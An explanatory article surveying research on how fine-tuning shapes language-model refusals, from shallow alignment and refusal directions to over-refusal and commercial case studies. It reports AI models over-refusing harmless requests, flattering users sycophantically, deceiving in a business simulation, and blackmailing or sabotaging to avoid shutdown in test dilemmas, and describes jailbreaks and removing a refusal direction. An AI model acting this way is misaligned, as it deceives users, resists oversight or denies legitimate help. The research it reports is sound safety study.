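Treating a refusal as a single choice is a reasonable approximation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests. That fell to 2% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained model could already continue a refusal but lacked the tendency to begin one.

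Qi and colleagues then compared each safety-trained model's token probabilities with those of its pretrained version, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of a response than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

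One explanation is that tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute little to training. A token with a probability of 0.99 pushes its own logit up by only 0.01. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that if a pretrained model is nearly certain how a refusal continues once it has begun, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to training. Their measurements support a weaker version of this assumption. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening words but levelled off well short of certainty. They point out that a probability around 0.5 is already high in ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

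Even when the model gives an example's next word a probability of only 0.5, the pushes from different examples can cancel. Suppose half the refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes its own word up by 0.5 and the other down by 0.5, so the pushes sum to zero over the whole set. Only the opening of the refusals, where the model's predictions differ systematically from the training data, receives a consistent push.

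Bach and colleagues instead explain the pattern by position, arguing that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every prediction that follows. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that helps compare the two explanations, because its responses assess the request before giving a decision and continuing accordingly. Training changed this model's predictions throughout the assessment and most of all around the decision, and the difference then faded. If position were the main cause, the largest change should still have been at the first tokens. The result fits better with the idea that training concentrates on the point where the response is still undecided, though it comes from a single design.

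If only a few tokens have to change, that helps explain why a few hundred examples are enough. Refusals may also have an advantage over answers because they tend to start with the same words. Suppose that in some context a model has a 30% probability of refusing, always starting with "I", and a 7% probability of starting an answer with each of ten other tokens. Sampling from these probabilities would produce a refusal three times in ten, but always picking the most probable token would produce one every time.

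### A direction for refusal

Research on models' internal activations suggests another reason why refusals spread. Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. All the activations at one position in one layer form a vector, and a direction is a fixed pattern in that vector that can stand for a trait. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

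$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing this direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

If refusal depends largely on one direction, training a model to refuse some prompts could make it refuse others too, by raising their activations along that direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation exceeds 5. The activation is 4.5 for a harmful request it currently answers, 4 for a question about killing weeds, and 1 for a question about watering roses. If fine-tuning added 1.5 to all three, the model would refuse the harmful request, as intended, but also the question about weeds. It would still answer the question about roses.

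Arditi and colleagues studied finished models, so they did not show that a few hundred refusals cause such a shift. They call their result an existence proof and note that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, repeated the calculation for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to 0. When they removed the safety direction, models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their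 abilities.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The more strongly the researchers added a direction, the more requests the models refused, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues broke the activations down further and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a subject or style.

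A cosine of 0.5 also means that the two directions are clearly related. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. When the cosine is 0.5, a step along one direction is also half a step along the other. Training a model to decline vague questions could therefore make it more likely to refuse for other reasons too, although Joad and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

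### Traces of narrow training

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can shift activations on unrelated text comes from models trained on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or play a word game. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position.

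The average difference was a recognisable trace of the training data. Adding a scaled-up version of it to the cake model's activations made the model write about baking in response to an unrelated request. An AI agent with this evidence and five prompts per model identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with fifty prompts but without the evidence.

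Minder and colleagues suspect that this bias is a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject, without learning when it was relevant. In the earlier arithmetic, the subject's share was 100% in every context. To test the idea, they reset the activations along the biased direction to their values in the original model. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them, so the bias had been making those predictions worse. In the third, resetting activations along almost any direction made predictions worse, so the result was unclear.

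The bias was also strong compared with the effects of other training. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the narrowly trained model with the pretrained one, even though that difference also included all the training that had made the model an assistant. Broad training on conversations left little or no such trace, so results from narrow experiments may exaggerate what happens with the varied mixtures of data that developers normally use.

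Minder and colleagues weakened the bias by mixing ordinary text into the training data. They kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added web text from a pretraining corpus. Just 4,000 web documents, 9% of the total, made the trace much weaker, and with 80,000 it was close to undetectable by one of their two measures. So little was probably needed because a model biased towards baking predicts other text badly. Each web document therefore produces a large gradient against the bias, just as each refusal did in a model that almost always answered. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which 4,000 documents had been enough to remove the trace.

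## Refusal data that spreads to harmless requests, and harmless data that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can make a model too likely to refuse or too willing to answer, even when the training examples are proper replies to their prompts. A model that refuses too often turns users away, and one that is too willing to answer will also help with harmful requests.

### More refusals, and then too many

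When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model without safety examples, it gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on standard benchmarks did not meaningfully decline. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000, it also gave overcautious replies to more than half of the 50 safe prompts with alarming wording.

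Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the early part of this curve in more detail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus random samples of different sizes from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, repeating the experiment ten times at each size. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that draw a harmful reply. Their prompts included wording designed to get past a model's safeguards.

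| Safety examples added | Share of the mixture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7% |

The first 250 examples Pham and colleagues added lowered the rate by about 44 points, and the next 750 lowered it by only 7. The later examples therefore improved safety only slightly, while over-refusal kept rising.

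Part of that problem may come directly from the data. Pham and colleagues sorted the safety examples with an automatic classifier and found that some contain refusals of harmless instructions. One instruction is to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the response begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky". The response is true and reasonable in tone, so a reviewer could easily approve it, but it teaches the model to treat a question about the law as a request for help with a crime.

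Refusals can also fail to spread to requests that a developer wants the model to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten questions, such as how to break into a house, as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house. When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. A model can refuse a harmless question because of one alarming word and still comply with a harmful request because its grammatical form differs from the training examples.

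### Training on difficult prompts

The models in those experiments started with little or no safety training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and tried to make it refuse the rest. They sampled 64 replies from the model to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. Three automatic judges voted on whether each reply was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 jailbreaks that drew both harmful and safe replies, and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies. Then they trained one version of the model on the half that had drawn harmful replies most often and another on a random half.

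Attack success on new jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32% after training on the hardest half and to 36% after training on the random half. Refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, refusals of plain harmless prompts rose even more, from 5% to 44–55%.

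As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on the same number of ordinary prompts with its own answers. It then refused 4.7% of plain harmless prompts, almost the same as before, so the jailbreak examples caused the increase. The model had also written all the replies in the jailbreak examples, and a panel of judges had approved them. But that training set contained no harmless requests, so nothing in it contradicted a rule of refusing everything.

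Gupta and colleagues then alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style, each with a helpful answer. In the 8B model, refusals fell to 14–17% for plain harmless prompts and 30–51% for harmless prompts in the jailbreak style, but both rates were still well above their original levels. Attack success rose slightly, to 5–8%.

The version with the hardest jailbreaks learned to distinguish harmful jailbreaks from harmless imitations to some extent, but it erred towards refusing. It refused about half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts and gave harmful replies to only 5% of the harmful ones. A model that could not tell the two apart would have refused half of each, since each made up half of the training set.

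### Harmless wording as a trigger

This remedy depends on harmless examples that resemble the refused ones. Xue and colleagues measured how close the resemblance has to be. They used harmless versions of refused requests, such as asking for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally instead of asking for help breaking into one and stealing documents. They had GPT-4o reword these harmless versions in three increasingly distant ways, then gave all of them to a model they had fine-tuned on the original refusals and harmless data.

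The model refused 71% of the harmless versions and 71% of close paraphrases. It refused 64% of rewordings that could drop one detail, and 45% of requests whose wording was only loosely related. Before fine-tuning, it had refused no more than 4% of any group. Refusal declined slowly with distance from the training examples.

Distance mattered much more when the harmless versions served as training data. In the comparison described earlier, the model refused 21% of everyday questions when trained with close matches and 57% when trained with general instructions. It refused 55% with the versions that could lose one detail and 60% with the loosely related ones, so nearly all the benefit of close matches was gone. This strongly supports the idea that the share within a context matters more than the overall proportions of the mixture.

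The closely matched instructions reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. Before safety training, the same model had refused 5% of the everyday questions. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that other models tend to refuse, its refusal rate rose from 17% to almost 100% with general instructions and to 59% with matched ones. The matched data also raised compliance with one set of harmful requests from 1.4% to 8%.

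The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other mixtures, because the general instructions worked so poorly in this experiment. The model trained with them refused 96% of school mathematics problems, whereas Bianchi and colleagues saw no drop in performance on ordinary benchmarks with a similar amount of general data. The most likely reason is that Xue and colleagues gave the refusals a large weight in the training loss. When they used reinforcement learning instead, with the same general instructions, the model refused none of the mathematics problems and only 7% of the everyday questions, but it still refused 98% of the prompts from the difficult benchmark. The training method therefore affected how far refusals spread to unrelated requests, but reinforcement learning did little to prevent refusals of requests that closely resembled the refused ones.

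### The stock sentence and the reasons

A developer can also change the refusals themselves. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow it. They trained models on different arrangements of the two, always with the same 256 harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on harmless questions with alarming wording and on one set of harmful requests.

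| Form of the safety responses | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

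Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless questions the model answered from 39% to 71%. A model trained on reasons alone still declines in effect, because it explains that the act is dangerous or illegal and gives no instructions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by four points on this test and did not rise on another, and there was no consistent difference in tests with jailbreaks. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, and the share of harmless questions it answered rose from 49% to 75%.

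In the most revealing variant, Kim and Kim opened every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet adding it reduced the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. Because it appeared in every safety response, it could mark alarming prompts as reliably as an apology would. A fixed opening also pushes the same few tokens in the same direction in every example, while the reasons given for refusing vary by request. Varying the refusal sentence helped somewhat, as this explanation would predict.

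Kim and Kim also tried to attach the stock sentence to particular words. In one version, only the responses to requests containing "shoot", about 51 of the 256, began with the sentence. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, and about as many questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" as before. The evidence is weaker for other words. When "money" was the chosen word, the share of money questions answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. The difference is only six points, or three questions out of 50.

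A similar effect occurs without any training. When Kim and Kim put a few safety examples in a pretrained model's prompt, the model answered 81% of the harmless questions if the examples gave only reasons and 52% if they also included the stock sentence. Gradient updates can't explain this difference, because the weights never changed. The model apparently learns a cruder rule from examples with a fixed opening, whether they appear in training or in a prompt.

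### How much ordinary data to add

Closely matched examples take work to write, while ordinary instructions are plentiful. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the accidental discovery that including too few ordinary instructions can increase over-refusal. The model of the same name is a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers increased the number of refusals in the training data to 1,539 but left the number of general instructions at 200. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, and the model declined half of a test set of 34 harmless prompts.

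They raised the number of general instructions to 1,700, which restored the share and cut over-refusal to 23.5%, from 17 refused harmless prompts to 8. Next they increased the examples of helping with benign requests from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about people in crisis, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%, or 4 prompts. The second improvement came from just 135 extra examples, though its size is uncertain because there were so few test prompts.

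Menezes and colleagues trained six more models with between 10% and 60% general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. This suggests that the best share is around 40% to 50%.

The scan by Menezes and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the share of general instructions from that of their number or the length of training, though they present it as a test of a single variable. They kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and raised the general share by increasing the number of general instructions from about 200 to about 2,700. This increased the whole mixture from roughly 2,000 to 4,500 examples, which made training longer, and reduced the share of refusals from 76% to 34%.

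The rise at 60% is also too small to rely on. With 34 test prompts, 5.9% is two refusals and 11.8% is four, and each point comes from one training run. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could be noise, although they saw the same pattern in both types of harmless prompt they tested. The drop from eleven refusals to two is less likely to be noise. Safety barely changed over the whole range, with each model refusing between 14 and 16 of the 16 harmful prompts. In larger tests, the final version of Manacá refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

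### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Adding safety examples can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. Without safety examples, Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 20%. Random examples from the Aegis collection lowered it to 7.5%, but random examples from the BeaverTails collection raised it to 59%. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B also became safer with Aegis and less safe with BeaverTails.

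Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. Some of the answers are unsafe, so a random sample could easily contain examples of compliance. Pham and colleagues had a model replace those unsafe answers with refusals, and the resulting data protected models better than a random sample of the answers labelled safe. A safety dataset's name is evidently a poor guide to what models learn from it, and the harm from BeaverTails is probably weak evidence about the effect of well-written refusals.

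Choosing the wrong examples from a good dataset can do as much damage. When Zhang and colleagues chose the longest responses from Aegis instead of random ones, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 54% of the time. A longer response isn't necessarily a clearer refusal, and some probably discuss the harmful request at length.

They also varied the amount of safety data in models fine-tuned on mathematics. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes increased harmful replies again. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model overfits to the kinds of harm its examples cover and learns less about others. In most of these comparisons, the safer models also refused more harmless prompts.

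Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same refusal sentence. For all three models, training on the prompts the model had answered produced a safer model than training on those it already refused. This fits how gradients work, since an example the model already predicts well produces only a small update. Their selection method applies the same idea to activations, choosing examples whose reference response shows a much stronger pattern of refusal than the model's own reply. With BeaverTails, it reduced Llama 3's attack success rate from 59% to 14%.

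### Ordinary instructions that weaken refusal

Refusal can also weaken when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Each run used 1,600 examples, and they repeated every combination of model and dataset with three seeds. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain many kinds of instructions and answers. Bianchi and colleagues had taken their general instructions from Alpaca, Dolly is a similar collection, and Code-Alpaca covers programming. The other two datasets each train a single task, with GSM8K covering school mathematics and MedQA covering medical exam questions.

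Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Of the three instruction datasets, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median increases in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after training on any of the three datasets. In two models, training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did.

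The single-task datasets usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, which raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Compliance also varied considerably by chance, typically differing by 5 points across the three seeds for the same model and dataset, and in one case by 26. In 4 of 40 model-dataset combinations, which include an eighth model, refusal counted as weakened with some seeds but not others. A developer who checked a single run could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a dataset.

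Zhang and colleagues found more damage from single tasks than Cao and colleagues did. Training on mathematics or multiple-choice questions often made a model noticeably less safe, especially at a higher learning rate or when its safeguards were already weak. Zhang and colleagues used about 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task, several times as many as Cao and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference. Their automatic judge also sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, whereas Cao and colleagues counted incoherent replies separately. Task data can't be assumed safe, but general instructions appear to carry more risk.

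A plausible reason is that harmful requests usually look like general instructions, with a verb such as "write", "explain" or "list" and a topic. Mathematics problems look quite different, so learning to answer them should have less effect on how the model responds to harmful requests.

One problem with this explanation is that a chat model already answers ordinary instructions almost every time, so training on more of them should hardly push it further towards answering. But the answers in a public dataset often start differently from the model's own, so training has to change the first tokens of its replies, and those tokens also determine whether it refuses. Gupta and colleagues' control run is consistent with this. They trained an 8B model on answers it had written itself, and its attack success rate rose by less than two points on two tests and by six on the third. Those increases are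 far smaller than the ones Cao and colleagues measured, although the models and tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

### The model still represents harm

A model that refuses less often may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the distinction but act on it less. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. They trained the probes to recognise harmful requests in the original models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

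They took readings at two points. One is the last token of the request, when the model has just processed everything the user wrote. The other comes slightly later, at the last of the fixed markers that the chat format places before the reply, where the model computes its first word. At each point they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests lie:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

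Here $\mu$ is the average score of each group and $\sigma$ is the spread within the groups. Dividing $d'$ after fine-tuning by $d'$ before gives the fraction of the separation that remains. If the averages were 10 apart with a spread of 2, $d'$ would be 5. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the averages, measured before the reply, typically shrank to 53% of its original size while the spread grew by 30%. In the example, that would leave a gap of 5.3 and a spread of 2.6, so $d'$ would be about 2, or 41% of its original value.

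At the end of the request, between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained in every model, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, a median of 38% remained in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. Within each model, the harmful requests it went on to answer had moved furthest. After 25 of the 200 training steps, about half the separation before the reply had gone, but compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

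So the models had not forgotten which requests were harmful. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins, and it helps explain how 1,600 harmless examples could undo so much of that training. But the probes don't show that the shift causes the compliance, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. Fine-tuning also changes the activations before the reply in other ways. A probe for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, also became somewhat worse at separating requests there, though its decline followed the loss of refusal much less closely.

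The probes also worked less well on unfamiliar material, partly because the harmful and harmless requests used to train them came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusal retained 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% before the reply, a smaller but still clear contrast.

Cao and colleagues also applied the same probes to the original chat models, using harmless prompts that other models tend to refuse. The probe just before the reply classed 47% to 83% of these prompts as harmful, while the one at the end of the request classed only 1% to 6% as harmful. A model may therefore represent a question about killing weeds as harmless and still tend to refuse it. If so, refusal data could strengthen that tendency and ordinary instructions could weaken it, with little effect on how the model represents the request.

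### Requests in a familiar style

The style of the training data affects which harmful requests a model will answer. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, noticed that many requests in safety benchmarks combine a harmful subject with an ordinary phrase about the answer's form, such as "create a list of". They removed these phrases from 2,134 requests and tested 36 chat models on both versions. Attacks succeeded more often with the phrase for 32 of the models. The comparison is imperfect because removing the phrase often leaves only a noun phrase, with no clear request.

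Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is more convincing, since it also changed the style of the training data. They took 1,000 harmless instructions and rewrote them to ask for a list, ask for a poem or specify no style. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and they removed any that touched on safety. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the different versions and tested each copy with harmful requests in every style. Harmful requests succeeded much more often when they were in the style the model had trained on. Mixing in more instructions without a style reduced the effect. It made little difference whether the phrase asking for a style came at the start or the end of the instruction.

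In the data with lists, every request for a list had received an answer, just as every jailbreak in Gupta and colleagues' data had received a refusal. The remedy is similar too. Adding a small number of refusals in the same style as the fine-tuning data protected the models best. Refused requests for lists worked best against list-style training, and refused requests for poems worked best against poem-style training. Xiao and colleagues compared this approach with five other defences on three models and two public instruction datasets, and only this one fully preserved refusal across the styles they tested.

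## Style and character training that changes behaviour on other tasks

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which anyone can retrain with one thing changed. Companies have reported similar side effects in their commercial models. Their reports cover larger models and real users, but outsiders can't repeat the training, and the companies seldom publish how much data they used. Much of this training concerned the style or character of a model's replies. Few standard tests measure these, so some side effects reached users before anyone found the cause.

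### A taste for goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched its replies for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase did not look alarming. Their use grew further with GPT-5.4, this time concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, in which the model was instructed to use playful language.

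The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses to users and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Responses with the personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the training used the Nerdy instructions, so this case can't show how little training is enough.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This explains the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but not the third of mentions that came from other conversations, because training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model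 used these words during training, with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Equal proportional increases with and without the Nerdy instructions suggest that the habit spread almost completely. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor, whatever that probability was. An increase of 1.6 turns 1% into almost 5%, and 0.01% into about 0.05%. So if training with the Nerdy instructions raised the logit for "goblin" equally with and without them, both rates would rise by about the same factor. Ordinary examples would have done little to stop this, because they barely lower the logit of a word that is already improbable.

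Later training probably strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other creatures such as raccoons and trolls. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4. It then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention them.

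OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence that the reward was the cause is circumstantial, though the findings are consistent with one another. The case also shows why reviewing examples one at a time can miss a problem. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

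Unlike the goblins, which came mainly from one reward, an earlier problem at OpenAI seems to have come from several changes at once. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers test many adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its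 first, simpler explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the update put too much weight on short-term feedback.

A small calculation shows how changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. If those signals have a weight of $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the honest reply leads by

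$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6) + w(0.5-0.9) = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

If one change gives users' reactions a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. A second such change raises the weight to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores 0.04 higher. If developers rescale rewards within each group of replies, as those of K2-Horizon did, the higher-scoring of two replies gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. Training would then reward the honest reply after either change alone, but the flattering one after both. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or said whether it rescales rewards this way.

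Before launch, the new model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. That was weaker evidence than it looked, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get a thumbs-up. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

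The release was complete on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. Its diagnosis remains an "early assessment". OpenAI did not report removing the changes one by one to see which mattered, so the published evidence doesn't show whether the昌changes caused the problem in combination or whether a single change caused it and the individual tests missed it.

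### Business skills and dishonesty

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, and lost something useful by doing so. The company has not published the data or its size, and says only that it monitors how different training environments affect its models' alignment when explaining how it discovered the problem.

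Both effects of the removal appeared in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but it made less money because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals with other agents. Anthropic is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

Opus 4.8 was also more honest outside that simulation. Anthropic had other models probe it in about 2,600 sessions of other simulated situations, and it did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of honesty. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. But it was less resistant to some attacks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic found that its other safeguards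 made up for the difference in practice. Removing the training against adversarial agents might have caused this weakness too, though Anthropic does not make that connection.

The two models differ in more than this training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs gives a second possible reason for the lost profits. When both models ran at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory more often and had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. At lower effort, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Poor memory probably explains part of the shortfall, and the missing training may explain the rest.

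Removing this training did not reliably prevent such behaviour in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the conduct of earlier models. Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had also deceived others in the simulation, so the business training in Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be the only source of such behaviour.

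Anthropic does not explain how business training led to dishonesty. The training may have scored results, which deception sometimes improved. Driving a hard bargain and misleading a supplier can both raise profits, and a reward based only on profit would not distinguish between them. The model would then have learned dishonesty along with business skills, much as other models learned to refuse harmless requests containing alarming words along with harmful requests.

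### Advice that taught more than practice

In those three cases, training affected more than its designers intended. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, by contrast, the first training examples had little effect even on the test they closely resembled.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many companies sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They used three tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

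The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system before a trial that would decide which of them kept the work. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not use such means and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misaligned actions fell only to 15%.

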